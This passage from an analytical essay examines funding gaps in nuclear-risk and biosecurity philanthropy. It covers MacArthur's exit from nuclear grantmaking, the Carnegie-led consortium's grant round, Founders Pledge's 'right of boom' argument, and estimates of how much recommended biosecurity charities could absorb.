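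The money was to come from the FTX Future Fund, which collapsed in November 2022. In December, Longview added a note to its announcement saying that the budget was undetermined and it was looking for new funders. The programme had only about $500,000 to allocate in 2023. By Toma's method, the expected gap had grown from $5 million a year to about $14.5 million, and the field's funding had shrunk to $32.5 million, close to the $32 million that Ruhl expected. The gap grew because FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, had failed, not because nuclear projects had become better or more numerous in those six months.

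Toma wrote that the exact size of the gap mattered less than how little money the whole field received. She didn't think new funders should simply fill the gap, and wrote that some organisations should merge or close. Funders sometimes keep a favourite group on what she calls "philanthropic life-support", giving it enough to survive but not enough to do much. Replacing MacArthur's grants one for one would preserve some of these groups.

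She suggested that new donors look instead at which groups had depended most on MacArthur and whether any of those did highly effective work. Her map of grants showed that MacArthur supported some of the field's largest organisations and several that had few other major funders. A 32% loss across the field could therefore mean a 10% loss for one group and an 80% loss for another. Larger groups might survive but cut a promising programme, which a donor could keep going for much less than the whole organisation costs.

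Toma also thought the field could use money for things it had hardly tried, such as lobbying, political donations and professional public relations. In 15 years she had seen nuclear experts hire a public relations firm successfully only once, during the campaign to ratify New START, the 2010 arms treaty between the United States and Russia. A funder willing to pay for lobbying would find a much larger gap than one that limits itself to research. Lockheed Martin alone spent $12.8 million on lobbying in 2020, though not all of it concerned nuclear weapons. Toma didn't know how much money would be enough to compete, or how effective lobbying is. She also listed as an open question how well existing organisations could absorb a large influx of money, which the $5 million shortfall doesn't answer because it was a forecast of income.

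Toma had "very high confidence" that MacArthur's withdrawal would cause a massive and potentially irreversible loss of experts. A few grantees gave the capstone's evaluators some evidence of this, saying that women and people of colour who had recently joined the field were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions. But the evaluators didn't count departures, so the scale of the loss is still unknown.

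### Benjamin Todd's case for $3 million a year

In 2024 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, argued more narrowly that smaller donors should together give Longview's nuclear programme at least $3 million a year. Robichaud and his new colleague, Matthew Gentzel, already worked there but had under $1 million on hand, and Open Philanthropy had not stepped in. With a few million dollars a year, the two could pick the best of the projects MacArthur had stopped funding and look for work the field had always neglected.

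Todd argued more broadly that nuclear philanthropy had fallen from about $50 million to $30 million a year while the danger was increasing. Russia had reportedly considered using nuclear weapons in Ukraine in 2022, and China was on course to triple its arsenal. The film *Oppenheimer* cost about $100 million to make, more than three times the field's annual philanthropic funding. Governments spend far more on nuclear security, but Todd argued that some work, such as lobbying, has to rely on private donors.

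The fall in funding adds only modestly to the case for giving more. If each doubling of funding achieves the same reduction in risk, as Ruhl's break-even model assumes, the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to the total. A fall from $50 million to $30 million makes the next dollar 67% more valuable, and a fall from $47 million to $32 million makes it 47% more valuable. An increase of that size could move a project from just below a donor's funding threshold to just above it, but it wouldn't turn a poor cause into an excellent one.

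The effect is much smaller if government money can substitute for philanthropy. Longview puts the US federal budget for civilian work on arms control, safeguards and threat reduction at about $2.3 billion a year. If philanthropy could only fund the same work as that budget, losing $15 million would raise the value of the next dollar by less than 1%. The actual increase is probably much closer to 47%, because federal agencies rarely pay outsiders to criticise their policies or to hold unofficial talks with rivals. Still, the decline in philanthropy matters much to a donor only if they believe private money can fund work that the government rarely does.

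Todd's stronger argument is that Longview had already paid to recruit two experienced grantmakers, who then had almost nothing to give away. Allocating $3 million doesn't take six times as much staff time as allocating $500,000, so extra money would have made better use of their salaries. Three million dollars is also only a fifth of what MacArthur used to give, and a team that has lost most of its planned budget should be able to find that much good work to fund.

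Todd acknowledged that he hadn't examined specific grants and that it was unclear how much policy work in this area could achieve. The $3 million was therefore his judgement of a sensible budget for the team, not the cost of a list of projects. He wasn't sure that the programme was a better use of money than AI safety or biosecurity, and he expected it to appeal most to donors sceptical about AI safety. He suggested that interested donors ask Robichaud which grants he would make with more money.

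Longview's nuclear team has since grown to four full-time grantmakers and made more than 50 grants, so Todd's figure is no longer a good estimate of the programme's funding gap.

### What 500 applications reveal

Most of these estimates start from the money that funders stopped giving. The Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers instead asked people what they would do with more funding. Carnegie Corporation, now the field's largest private funder, set it up with Founders Pledge, Longview, the peace organisation PAX sapiens and an anonymous donor. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announced* (2025) puts the launch support at up to $10.2 million, including up to $4 million over two years from Carnegie. Members keep control of their own grants, according to Open Nuclear Network's *PAX sapiens joins new philanthropic consortium to reduce nuclear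 risks*, and the consortium offers matching money for proposals that several members back.

The initiative's $10.2 million over two years works out to $5.1 million a year, about a third of what MacArthur gave. Some of it may not be new money, since Carnegie and Longview already funded nuclear work and might have spent their contributions on it anyway.

Carnegie's *Call for Proposals* (2025) let applicants to the first round ask for $50,000 to $750,000 over two years, starting with a concept note of no more than 1,000 words. Applicants didn't need experience in nuclear policy and could submit several proposals. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) lists the 12 winners, which received between $190,000 and $680,000 each. About 2.4% of the nearly 500 applications won grants. Longview calls $68 million of the proposals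 promising, about 12 times the $5.44 million awarded.

This is good evidence that the consortium could have spent somewhat more without a sharp drop in quality. With so many applications, it would be surprising if the thirteenth-best proposal were far worse than the twelfth. The next million dollars would probably have funded work nearly as good as the weakest winning projects, but it is much harder to say the same of the next $60 million.

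Reaching $68 million would take at least 91 proposals at the maximum of $750,000 each, or about 150 at the average award size. At least 18% of the applications must therefore have counted as "promising", compared with the 2.4% that won. Applying took little effort, and only applicants who passed the first stage had to write a full proposal.

Adding up proposals also overstates what the applicants could spend. If an institute submits four $400,000 projects that all depend on the same two researchers, it adds $1.6 million to the total but may have time for only one or two of the projects. The consortium's members may also have funded some applicants separately, since each member could contact applicants individually after the joint round.

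The $68 million total is too low in another respect, because the call was for new or expanded projects and didn't invite requests for ordinary running costs, the kind of support MacArthur's anchor organisations had received. Those groups could be in serious financial trouble without their shortfalls being counted in the total. Carnegie funds some continuing work separately. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded* (2026) lists 20 grants announced on the same day as the consortium's awards. Eight, worth about $3 million, were Carnegie's share of the consortium projects. The other 12 came to about $5.2 million, nearly as much as the whole consortium round.

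The size of the funding gap depends heavily on the quality of the unfunded proposals, as a rough calculation shows. About $62.6 million in proposals went unfunded. Suppose that each project lasts two years and that other funders would pay for a fifth of the good ones.

| Share of the unfunded money that meets the bar | Room for more funding per year |
|---|---|
| 10% | $2.5 million |
| 25% | $6.3 million |
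| 50% | $12.5 million |

The first row is close to Todd's $3 million, and even the last is below the $15 million that MacArthur used to give. The first seems more likely than the last because applying was so easy, but only the reviewers could say. Donors would benefit most from knowing the cost of the proposals that reviewers wanted to fund but couldn't afford. The consortium has released a report on who applied, what they proposed and how it chose the winners, mainly to help future applicants.

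The first round used a little over half of the $10.2 million. If the members had thought the remaining proposals were exceptional, they could have funded more of them and raised money for the next round later. Their decision not to is weak evidence against there being many excellent unfunded projects. The evidence is weak because they had planned from the start to hold further calls, and some of the pledged money may not have been available yet.

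The consortium's second call closed on 29 May 2026, with decisions due in late autumn or winter. In late November, Longview was still reporting awards only from the first round. The ratios from the two rounds will be hard to compare because Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Second Call for Proposals* (2026) raised the maximum grant to $1 million over three years. If the same number of projects requested the maximum in each round, the total requested would rise by a third, while the amount requested per year would fall by about 11%.

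## Which nuclear work do advisors say is underfunded?

Founders Pledge has argued since 2023 that donors neglect work on what happens after a nuclear war starts. Longview Philanthropy also considers such work but gives priority to deterrence and arms control, which it supports through research, unofficial diplomacy and training.

### The case for preparing for a nuclear war

Ruhl calls work that takes effect after the first use of a nuclear weapon "right of boom". This work includes research on how to stop a small nuclear war from growing, hotlines that leaders could use to end one, civil defence, and ways to grow food with little sunlight. Disarmament and peace activism are "left of boom", meaning they take effect before the first use. Deterrence belongs on both sides, because a country can still try to deter its enemy from firing a second weapon.

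The argument first appeared in Founders Pledge's *Philanthropy to the right of boom* and starts from the claim that large nuclear wars are disproportionately worse than small ones. The Hiroshima bomb killed about 70,000 to 140,000 people, so 100 such bombs would kill 7 million to 14 million if deaths rose in proportion. A 2022 study by Xia and colleagues, which Ruhl cites, estimated that a war of that size between India and Pakistan would kill 27 million people directly. Over 250 million more could starve because soot from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests.

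Scientists disagree about how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere, and many of the models with high death tolls assume that people wouldn't adapt how they farm. Ruhl argues that halving the famine estimate would still leave more than 100 million deaths, though the strongest sceptics would cut it by much more than half. The studies he reviews range from nearly 2°C of global cooling to slight cooling that mostly affects polar regions and might cause little famine.

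Vasco Grilo pointed out that in Xia's results, the number of people without food rises roughly in proportion to the soot. If soot rises in proportion to the number of weapons, a war ten times as large is only about ten times as bad. That weakens the claim that larger wars are disproportionately worse, but the practical conclusion still holds, since stopping a war at 100 weapons instead of 1,000 would still prevent 90% of the famine. Ruhl also thinks the largest wars could cause a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, which a model of one famine can't measure.

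Grilo also questioned whether work on the worst wars deserves more money just because it gets so little. Deadlier wars are much rarer, and he calculated from their historical pattern that wars 1,000 times as deadly should get only 0.00158% as much spending. But his formula compares wars of exactly 1 million deaths with wars of exactly 1 billion. It is more sensible to compare wars of 1–2 million deaths with wars of 1–2 billion. By the same pattern, the deadlier group then accounts for about 1.6% as many expected deaths as the other, which is still a small share. However, almost all the wars behind the pattern involved no nuclear weapons, and arsenals of thousands of warheads probably make the worst wars more likely than the pattern implies.

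Ruhl next argues that nobody can count on preventing nuclear war indefinitely, so some donors should pay to limit the damage. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, a Soviet submarine captain wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, and one officer, Vasili Arkhipov, vetoed it. Ruhl averages several published estimates and gets a probability of nuclear war of just under 1% a year. If that is right and stays constant, the chance of at least one nuclear war in 50 years is about 39%.

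### Counting the grants

The last step in the argument is that hardly any donors fund right-of-boom work. Ruhl searched the Peace and Security Funding Index and other records and listed 19 entries worth $16.7 million, which Founders Pledge published with the original report. He was sure that nine were right of boom and marked the other ten "unclear". Because he counted all 19, he treats the resulting share, one-thirtieth of nuclear philanthropy, as an upper bound.

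Ratios that Grilo calculated from Ruhl's estimates imply total nuclear philanthropy of about $530 million between 2012 and 2022. Funding differed widely between types of nuclear work.

| Type of work | Amount | Share of all nuclear philanthropy |
|---|---|---|
| Research on the effects of nuclear war, mainly on climate | $7.98 million | 1 in 66 |
| Food after a catastrophe | $4.47 million | 1 in 118 |
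| Escalation, and command and control | $1.00 million | 1 in 530 |
| Unclear | $3.26 million | 1 in 162 |
| Total | $16.71 million | 1 in 32 |

Leaving out the unclear grants lowers the share to about 1 in 39. The list also counts one $500,000 grant to Berkeley twice, which makes the total slightly too high. But the index probably misses other grants, so the true share could be higher than 1 in 30.

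Ruhl's argument depends mostly on the possibility of stopping a small war from becoming a large one, but only $1 million clearly went to that work. More than half of the money he was sure was right of boom went to Rutgers University for research on the effects of nuclear war. David, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of Founders Pledge's *Philanthropy to the Right of Boom*, argued that much of this research is meant to prevent war. Without the Rutgers grants, the share of funding that is clearly right of boom falls to about 1 in 97.

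Two-thirds of the $16.7 million came from Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Traditional nuclear foundations therefore neglected this work even more than the overall share suggests, but the largest funder of catastrophic risk reduction did support it. A donor considering research on nuclear winter or emergency food has reason to ask whether Coefficient Giving would fund it anyway. The share also depends heavily on a few large grants. The grants listed for 2020 alone total $7.2 million, about 15% of a typical year's nuclear philanthropy.

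Founders Pledge suggests that this neglect could make a donation 30 times as effective, or more. This assumes that both kinds of work have equal potential and that each doubling of spending achieves the same amount. If work right of boom could achieve only a tenth as much per doubling, a donation would be 3 times as effective. James Acton's explanation suggests that funders and researchers have avoided the work for political reasons rather than because it wouldn't succeed. He says people on the left don't want to admit that anyone could control a nuclear war, because that might justify new low-yield weapons, while people on the right fear looking like Dr. Strangelove.

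Ruhl's count also leaves out government spending. US Strategic Command plans how the United States would fight a nuclear war and, if possible, end it on acceptable terms. Ruhl could not find out how much it spends on this planning, and secrecy may make it impossible to know. Acton sees the military's interest as a reason to fund researchers outside it, because the military would be an audience for their work and because its own planners think mostly about how to win.

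### Would the work make war more likely, or achieve nothing?

Some critics worry that planning for a limited nuclear war makes it look winnable. Ruhl replies that wars can start by accident, whatever leaders think of their chances, and that civil defence could make an attacker less certain of what a strike would achieve. Grilo questions this second argument because research on the causes of war suggests that uncertainty makes war more likely. They may mean different kinds of uncertainty, since a state that doubts its weapons will work has a reason to hold back, while one that underestimates its enemy's willingness to fight has a reason to attack.

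Whether preparation does more good than harm depends on the size of the two effects. If it reduced the harm from a nuclear war by 10%, it would do more good than harm unless it also made war at least about 11% more likely. A few research grants seem unlikely to change either the harm or the probability by that much.

Another common objection is that nobody can limit a nuclear war once it has begun. Founders Pledge replies that nobody knows whether this is true. A commenter named Stephen made a better version of the objection. He argued that philanthropists may be unable to affect escalation, even if it is far from certain, because leaders struggle to control wars and a few people make most of the wartime decisions under great pressure. Ruhl agreed that this was probably the biggest problem with his proposal, but he expected some easy successes because so few people had tried.

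He suggested studying how to contain a nuclear war with North Korea and how enemies could communicate their terms for peace after nuclear use. Both studies would have to take place before a war, while outsiders still have access to officials, which partly answers Stephen. But an American plan to keep a war limited also depends on the enemy. Ruhl cites research by Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel, who found that Chinese experts generally don't believe anyone could control escalation after the first nuclear strike. Talks with China on the subject are therefore more useful but less likely to succeed.

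### The dispute over late spending

Grilo argued that expected spending after a war should count, even at a 30-fold discount. In a further reply, Ruhl wrote that private donors make more difference before a disaster, because governments and the public send large amounts of aid afterward. He compared this to pandemic preparedness before 2020, which in retrospect was a better use of money than Covid relief.

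Johannes Ackva objected that society should hardly prepare for rare catastrophes at all if early spending were only 30 times as effective as spending afterwards. His objection mostly holds if the chance of war is 0.1% a year. A promise to spend a dollar after a war then has an expected cost of 0.1 cents a year, so preparation that costs a dollar and lasts one year must do 1,000 times as much good per dollar to break even. If it lasts 20 years, the chance of a war in that period is about 2%, and the break-even multiplier falls to about 50. At a multiplier of 30, only preparations that last at least 34 years are worthwhile.

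This shows only that most people who favour preparation must believe the multiplier is above 30, not that it is. Grilo accepted that early spending was probably more effective. He added that a 30-fold difference would mean only that prevention and damage limitation were about equally neglected, and that both could still be much better uses of money than most government spending. Ackva agreed that even prevention is extremely neglected, with less than a hundredth of the philanthropic funding that climate change receives.

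Ruhl's conclusion can hold even if the multiplier is finite. His count implies about $1.5 million a year of early spending right of boom. Adding Grilo's $1 billion a year of expected late spending, divided by the multiplier, gives the total to compare with the roughly $30 million a year spent on prevention. Work right of boom is still at least ten times as neglected as prevention if the multiplier is above roughly 670, which it probably is for hotlines and talks with rivals.

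### Three-power deterrence

Ruhl's first choice of project was research on deterrence among the United States, Russia and China. Most Cold War theory assumed two main rivals, but China is adding roughly 100 warheads a year and is on course to have more than 1,000 by 2030, according to Longview. In his review of Ruhl's guide, James Scouras warns that American forces large enough to deter either Russia or China might not deter a joint attack by both, and that fear of such an attack could start an arms race. A third power could also reduce the danger, for example by calming a crisis between the other two, and Ruhl doesn't claim to know which effect is stronger.

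The project would study how to keep the three-way relationship stable and how to limit a war if deterrence fails. Ruhl admits these aims often conflict. He wants to spread the money across several institutions, including hawkish and conservative ones, so that the research has some chance of influencing Republican administrations.

He priced the larger programme he proposed at $250,000 to $500,000 a year per institution, so $1 million a year would fund two to four institutions and $10 million would fund 20 to 40. Ten million dollars is nearly a third of what he thought the whole field received. He doesn't show that 20 capable teams exist, and in 2023 he knew of only one US-China Track 2 dialogue (unofficial talks between experts or former officials of rival states) devoted to nuclear issues. The field could probably have used $1 million well immediately, but spending $10 million well would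 have meant recruiting and training people first.

He gives no cost estimates for his other proposals. One is research on "winter-safe deterrence", which means changing targets, bomb sizes and explosion heights to reduce soot without making an enemy less afraid to attack. Another is to check the field's conventional wisdom. He cites Johns Hopkins researchers who examined charts of wartime deaths that senior US defence officials often used, and found that nobody could reproduce them from real data.

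### Unofficial talks with rivals

Founders Pledge now gives more prominence to unofficial dialogues. It estimates that philanthropic funding for dialogues between the United States and its rivals totals $1 million to $4 million a year, and describes itself as one of the largest funders. The estimate covers current spending, not how much more the organisers could use. It also seems to include dialogues on subjects other than nuclear weapons, since Founders Pledge counts talks on AI safety as part of the same work.

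The range is probably wide partly because the total depends on what is counted. Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy* lists a $200,000 grant for talks on strategic nuclear risks run by Pacific Forum and CFISS. It also lists dialogues that were part of a $2.4 million grant to the Carnegie Endowment and a $3 million grant to RAND, a research organisation. The annual total could look closer to $1 million or to $4 million, depending on how much of those two grants paid for the talks.

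At $200,000 each, current funding would pay for 5 to 20 dialogues a year. The usefulness of another 5 depends on who would attend. In 2024 China called off official arms control talks with the United States because of weapons sales to Taiwan, according to Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025). Unofficial talks become more valuable when official ones stop, but a government that has withdrawn from official talks may also discourage its experts from joining unofficial ones.

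Poor coordination may be as much of a problem as lack of money. Founders Pledge reports that the American dialogues are so fragmented that some duplicate each other while other topics get no attention. In 2024 it worked with the US National Academy of Sciences to design the Conclave on Great Powers and Extreme Risks, a forum where people involved in the various dialogues meet twice a year, and granted it $429,000. If some existing talks overlap, paying for more of the same would achieve less than the small total funding for dialogues suggests, so donors have reason to ask which topic a new dialogue would add. In 2025 Founders Pledge supported a new dialogue among the United States, Russia and China, addressing one of the gaps Ruhl had identified two years earlier.

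### Longview's priorities

Longview funds applied research, dialogues and the training of technical experts for government. It concentrates on how new military technology, especially AI, affects deterrence, and on competition among the nuclear powers now that New START has expired.

Ruhl's guide illustrates the concern about AI with RYaN, a Soviet programme from the 1980s that tried to predict a nuclear attack from signs such as the amount of blood in Western blood banks. A government might now use machine learning for the same purpose, but the system would have no real surprise attacks to learn from and could give false warnings. AI could also reduce the risk by improving threat assessment or giving leaders more time to decide. Founders Pledge shares the concern and funds agreements to make military AI less dangerous.

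New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the American and Russian arsenals without treaty limits for the first time since the 1970s. No successor is under negotiation, so Longview pays researchers to study what a future agreement could contain and how to persuade reluctant governments to negotiate. It wants proposals ready for when politicians take an interest, as Nunn and Lugar did in 1991. Much of this research will go unused unless the politics change, just as most work "right of boom" (on what happens after nuclear weapons are used) will go unused unless there is a war. A change in politics is more likely than a war, but the work right of boom would matter far more if it were needed.

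Both advisors concentrate on wars among the United States, Russia and China, and both think small grants can influence governments. They differ mainly in how they choose projects. Ruhl looks for work that other funders have avoided for bad reasons, while Longview starts from ways of reaching the small circle of people who make nuclear policy. Longview's Matthew Gentzel wrote in his review of Ruhl's guide that people with neglected expertise could still make progress on prevention, even though prevention as a whole is not neglected within the field. If he is right, the share of money going to each side of "boom" (before or after nuclear weapons are used) doesn't reliably show where the best projects are. Longview doesn't say how much money each of its priorities could absorb, so a donor can't compare them with Ruhl's prices.

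Longview funds some work on controlling escalation, ending wars and helping civilisation survive, though it lists these only among the "other areas" it considers. Carnegie Corporation of New York names Longview and itself, but not Founders Pledge, as supporters of a $650,000 project at the think tank New America on whether countries can restore deterrence after it fails. Carnegie also lists $385,000 for wargames on how limited nuclear strikes affect escalation. Together the two projects cost slightly more than all the grants on Ruhl's list that clearly went to escalation or command and control, so donors may now neglect this work less than they did when he counted.

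## What do advisors think is missing in biosecurity?

Biosecurity is work to prevent, detect and contain dangerous outbreaks, whether from nature, laboratory accidents or deliberate attacks. Governments already spend heavily on it. The US government spent about $24 billion in 2023, according to the Council on Strategic Risks. Founders Pledge still calls the field severely underfunded. When GiveWell looked into biosecurity in January 2014, it found that the US government had spent nearly $6 billion on it in 2012 but that philanthropists were hardly involved.

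### Why billions of dollars may not be enough

In Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks* (October 2023), a companion to his nuclear guide, Ruhl argues that governments and traditional foundations neglect the outbreaks that matter most. A few of the largest pandemics outweigh many smaller ones combined, and he thinks an engineered pathogen could be worse than anything in nature. If 1% of outbreaks caused half of all deaths, a government that spread its budget evenly across outbreaks would spend only 1% of it on those outbreaks.

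Founders Pledge estimates that less than 2% of government spending on health security is relevant to preventing catastrophic pandemics. That estimate depends on what counts as relevant, since a factory that can make flu vaccine quickly might also help in a much worse outbreak. Two per cent of a $24 billion budget is still $480 million a year, which is probably several times what philanthropists spend on the same risks. 80,000 Hours' *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks* puts current spending in the billions and calls the problem only "somewhat neglected".

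Ruhl's interviews help explain why Covid didn't change governments' priorities. Jason Matheny, the head of RAND and a former White House official, told him in May 2023 that policymakers were "sick and tired" of hearing about the pandemic and paying for it. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, said that Covid had left officials little appetite to prepare for anything bigger. A former senior US policymaker thought that if philanthropists didn't fund this work, nobody would. Inglesby had an interest in the answer, because Founders Pledge already recommended his centre to donors. Still, people who have worked in government are well placed to know what it won't pay for, even if they can't say how much a donor could usefully spend instead.

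The GHS Index's *Bigger than COVID-19*, a 2021 assessment of national preparedness, also found governments badly unprepared. Countries averaged 29.6 out of 100 on the capacities that matter most in a catastrophic outbreak. Some of those capacities, such as emergency response, are far too expensive for philanthropists to provide, so their best option is often to persuade governments to redirect existing spending.

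Ruhl also wrote in the guide that the field had lost millions of dollars in philanthropic funding because FTX collapsed and other funders left.

### The gaps on Ruhl's list

In Founders Pledge's *Our biosecurity and pandemic prevention strategy in a nutshell* (2024), Ruhl favors measures that work against many pathogens, including unknown ones. Governments have often prepared for outbreaks by listing known threats and developing a response to each. He compares this to a game of whack-a-mole, because nature or an attacker can always produce something that isn't on the list. He also wants donors to support policy advocacy and to train more people to work on the worst scenarios.

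Laboratories can order custom-made DNA from commercial suppliers, which can check both the customer and the order before shipping. In early 2024 the United States required these checks only for federally funded projects. Screening costs a supplier money and sometimes loses it a sale, while everybody shares the benefit, so careful companies are at a disadvantage against careless ones. Cheap screening tools that every supplier can use would reduce that disadvantage, but because the trade is international, no single government is responsible for providing them.

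AI developers have a similar incentive to skimp on safeguards against biological misuse, since these can also frustrate legitimate scientists. SecureBio, a research charity that tests AI models for biological risks, reports in *Building a three day early warning* (2026) that leading models now outscore every human expert it has tested in that expert's own field. AI companies usually pay for SecureBio's tests of their models. Independent donations could make testers less reliant on the companies they assess.

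**Germicidal light.** Far-UVC is ultraviolet light that inactivates germs in the air and may be safe to use in occupied rooms. *Exploring Far-UVC*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a study in which the light cleaned a room's air as well as replacing it 184 times an hour would, while hospital operating rooms need only 20 air changes an hour. This is one of the best results so far, and researchers still lack data on safety and effectiveness in ordinary buildings. Manufacturers have little reason to pay for trials that would provide these data, because proof that one company's lamps are safe would also help its competitors. Building owners would also pay the full cost of the lamps, even though some of the benefit would go to people elsewhere who avoid catching infections from visitors to the building.

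**Protective equipment.** People who run hospitals, power stations and food supplies can't all stay at home during a pandemic. Reusable respirators, such as rubber half-masks with replaceable filters, fit and protect better than disposable masks and last longer in storage. A hospital has little reason to buy enough of them for a pandemic that may never come, but governments could stockpile them. The idea has spread beyond advisors concerned with extreme risks. The National Academy of Medicine's *Closing the Deal* (2025), a set of recommendations on paying for pandemic preparedness, also mentions these respirators.

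**Early warning.** Most disease surveillance looks for known pathogens. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, such as wastewater, so it can also detect new ones. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, argues that falling costs and better AI could transform US detection within two to three years. But a city that pays for monitoring bears the whole cost of a warning that helps the entire world, and in a normal year it has little to show for the money. Public grants for new technology can also be small. *Biosecurity Frontiers*, a UK government competition in 2026, offered up to £2 million in total for detection, medicine and protective systems, which would barely be enough to start a national monitoring network.

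**Adaptable medicines.** Scientists can quickly adapt some methods of making vaccines and drugs, known as platforms, to a new disease. Companies tend to underinvest in preparing these because they can't sell a vaccine for a disease that doesn't yet exist. For a small donor, this is probably the weakest item on the list, because large foundations already spend heavily on fast vaccine development and Ruhl notes great uncertainty about whether such medicines would work against the worst threats. He thinks germicidal light is a better bet than a new vaccine for a known natural virus, because it is more neglected and works against more pathogens.

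These are good reasons to expect too little investment, but they don't show how much is missing. Far-UVC might need a few carefully designed trials, which could cost a few million dollars, while a national warning system would need money every year it operates. Adding the two into a single "biosecurity gap" would be of very little use to a donor.

### How much more could the recommended charities use?

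Founders Pledge followed the guide with specific recommendations, beginning with SecureBio and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), according to its *New research and recommendations on catastrophic biological risks* (2023). IBBIS develops practical safeguards for bioscience, including tools for DNA screening.

Founders Pledge also arranged a $3 million grant to help launch IBBIS. The money came from its donors, acting on its advice, and not from its pooled fund, which had granted only about $1.9 million in total before 2025. The grant was nearly as large as the fund's total giving through 2025, so the fund's accounts greatly understate how much money Founders Pledge directs. The $3 million was for starting IBBIS and doesn't indicate how much the organisation could use once it was running.

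In early 2024 Founders Pledge reported a $150,000 grant to Blueprint Biosecurity, which draws up detailed plans for promising technologies. Blueprint spent two years on a 266-page plan for far-UVC research. In *Blueprint Biosecurity* (2024), a full recommendation that June, Founders Pledge wrote that the organisation has "significant ability to absorb more funding" across all its priorities. The recommendation gives no dollar figure, so a donor can't tell whether the next $100,000 or the next $10 million would still do much good.

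The evidence in the recommendation is mostly about the quality of Blueprint's work. Experts praised its focus on the worst pandemics and its influence on policy. Its director, Jake Swett, had earlier helped to lead work on the Apollo Program for Biodefense, a plan that a presidential adviser credited as an inspiration for an $88 billion White House budget request. That is an impressive record of influence, though the request covered five years and was only a proposal to Congress. The record also provides little evidence about whether Blueprint could double its staff without lowering its standards.

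Blueprint Biosecurity has since started to fund other researchers. Its *Pathogen Agnostic Biothreat Detection RFP* invites proposals for better ways to find and identify pathogens by sequencing. A grantmaker can use a lot of money without hiring many people, so its room for more funding depends more on how many good researchers apply and whether another funder would have supported them.

Founders Pledge's *Two recent grants supporting next-gen PPE policy advocacy* (2024) describes a $539,800 grant to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security to persuade Congress to stock better respirators. The contents of the US Strategic National Stockpile are partly secret, but the centre believes, after speaking to experts, that it relies heavily on disposable masks. Founders Pledge expected the grant to roughly triple the centre's resources for this goal, which implies they were previously about $270,000.

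Tripling a small programme is plausible evidence that the money made new work possible. It also means that a second grant of the same size would be less valuable, unless the centre had more members of Congress to reach or more research to do. The benefit depends on Congress, which may ignore even an excellent campaign. Founders Pledge hopes that government purchases would also encourage manufacturers to improve the equipment, which would have a much larger effect than anything the grant could buy directly.

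Another grant gave Blueprint $84,000 for a workshop in Singapore, where officials and experts from East and Southeast Asia could discuss how to prepare better equipment. The countries involved have a combined population of over 700 million, and several are important makers of protective equipment. The workshop had little use for funding beyond that grant.

SecureBio provides the clearest evidence that a lack of money was holding work back. In late 2024 the Nucleic Acid Observatory (2024), its early-warning project, told potential donors that lack of funding was the main limit on many of its efforts. Charities asking for money often say this, but SecureBio later gave a specific example. It had built a laboratory that could process more than 80 samples a week but was running it well below capacity because sequencing supplies were too expensive. The staff, equipment and method were already in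 place, so extra money could directly increase monitoring.

The OpenAI Foundation has now given SecureBio $17.2 million to fill much of that gap. Over a year, SecureBio plans to get results from a sample in three days instead of fourteen, expand nasal swab collection to three more cities and sequence far more material. SecureBio says a system able to protect a whole country would need significantly more money. Further donations would now go toward building that national network, which would need new sites and probably government support, rather than toward using idle capacity, which was the cheap part of the gap.

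Founders Pledge's *Research database* still lists its October 2023 recommendation of SecureBio as active, and its newest active biosecurity recommendations date from June 2024. SecureBio may well remain an excellent organisation, but a 2023 estimate of its room for more funding is no longer much use.

### Do other foundations already fill the gap?

Founders Pledge puts philanthropic funding for catastrophic biosecurity at "tens to low hundreds of millions" of dollars a year. A rough count that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2024 used a broader definition and put foundations' total biosecurity spending at about $1 billion a year. The largest funders were the Wellcome Trust (around $370 million) and the Gates Foundation (around $330 million). The count's breakdown by type of work shows why people can disagree about whether the field is short of money.

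| Type of work | Estimated philanthropic funding per year |
|---|---|
| Fast vaccine development | $309 million |
| Disease surveillance | $205 million |
| Research on how pathogens cause disease | $197 million |
| Treatments | $142 million |
| Antimicrobial resistance | $114 million |
| Work aimed at catastrophic biological risks | $38 million |
| Protective equipment | $4 million |
| Everything else | $27 million |

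The figures are crude because they assume that each foundation divides its money equally among its stated priorities. The total could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. But even if the errors are large, vaccines and surveillance would still have far more money than protective equipment.

Some people who discussed the count argued that so many funders are unlikely to miss many important projects. They also pointed out that vaccine research and stronger health systems in poor countries would help against both engineered and natural pandemics. Others replied that most large foundations concentrate on a narrow set of natural diseases, and that if they all prepare for similar outbreaks, they can all leave the same gap.

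The disagreement is mostly about how much of the other money would help in the worst cases. If 10% of the roughly $1 billion outside the catastrophic category is equally useful against catastrophic pandemics, it adds about $100 million to the $38 million, making the field 3.6 times as large. If each doubling of funding reduces risk by the same amount, the next dollar is then worth less than a third as much as it would be if only the $38 million counted. If only 1% is equally useful, it adds $10 million and lowers the value of the next dollar by about a fifth.

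The percentage of outside spending that is relevant to severe pandemics probably differs by type of work. Spending on fast vaccines must be relevant to some of them, and methods for monitoring ordinary diseases can help people find unusual ones. Money for antimicrobial resistance does much less to advance far-UVC or respirators. It is therefore reasonable to believe that biosecurity has plenty of funders and that some items on Ruhl's list have hardly any.

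Biosecurity charities can sometimes raise money from funders outside the field. For example, software that identifies engineered pathogens might also help track drug-resistant infections, so the team developing it could apply to the much larger foundations that fund work on those infections. A donor who funds the team without asking about other sources may be replacing money it could have raised elsewhere.

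### Dependence on Coefficient Giving

Money aimed specifically at catastrophic outbreaks comes mainly from funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most beneficial ways to use money and time. The 2024 discussion put their share of such philanthropy at over 80%. This estimate is partly circular because the count includes a $38 million category made up of those funders' own spending. It is more useful to know that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, supplied about $30 million of that $38 million.

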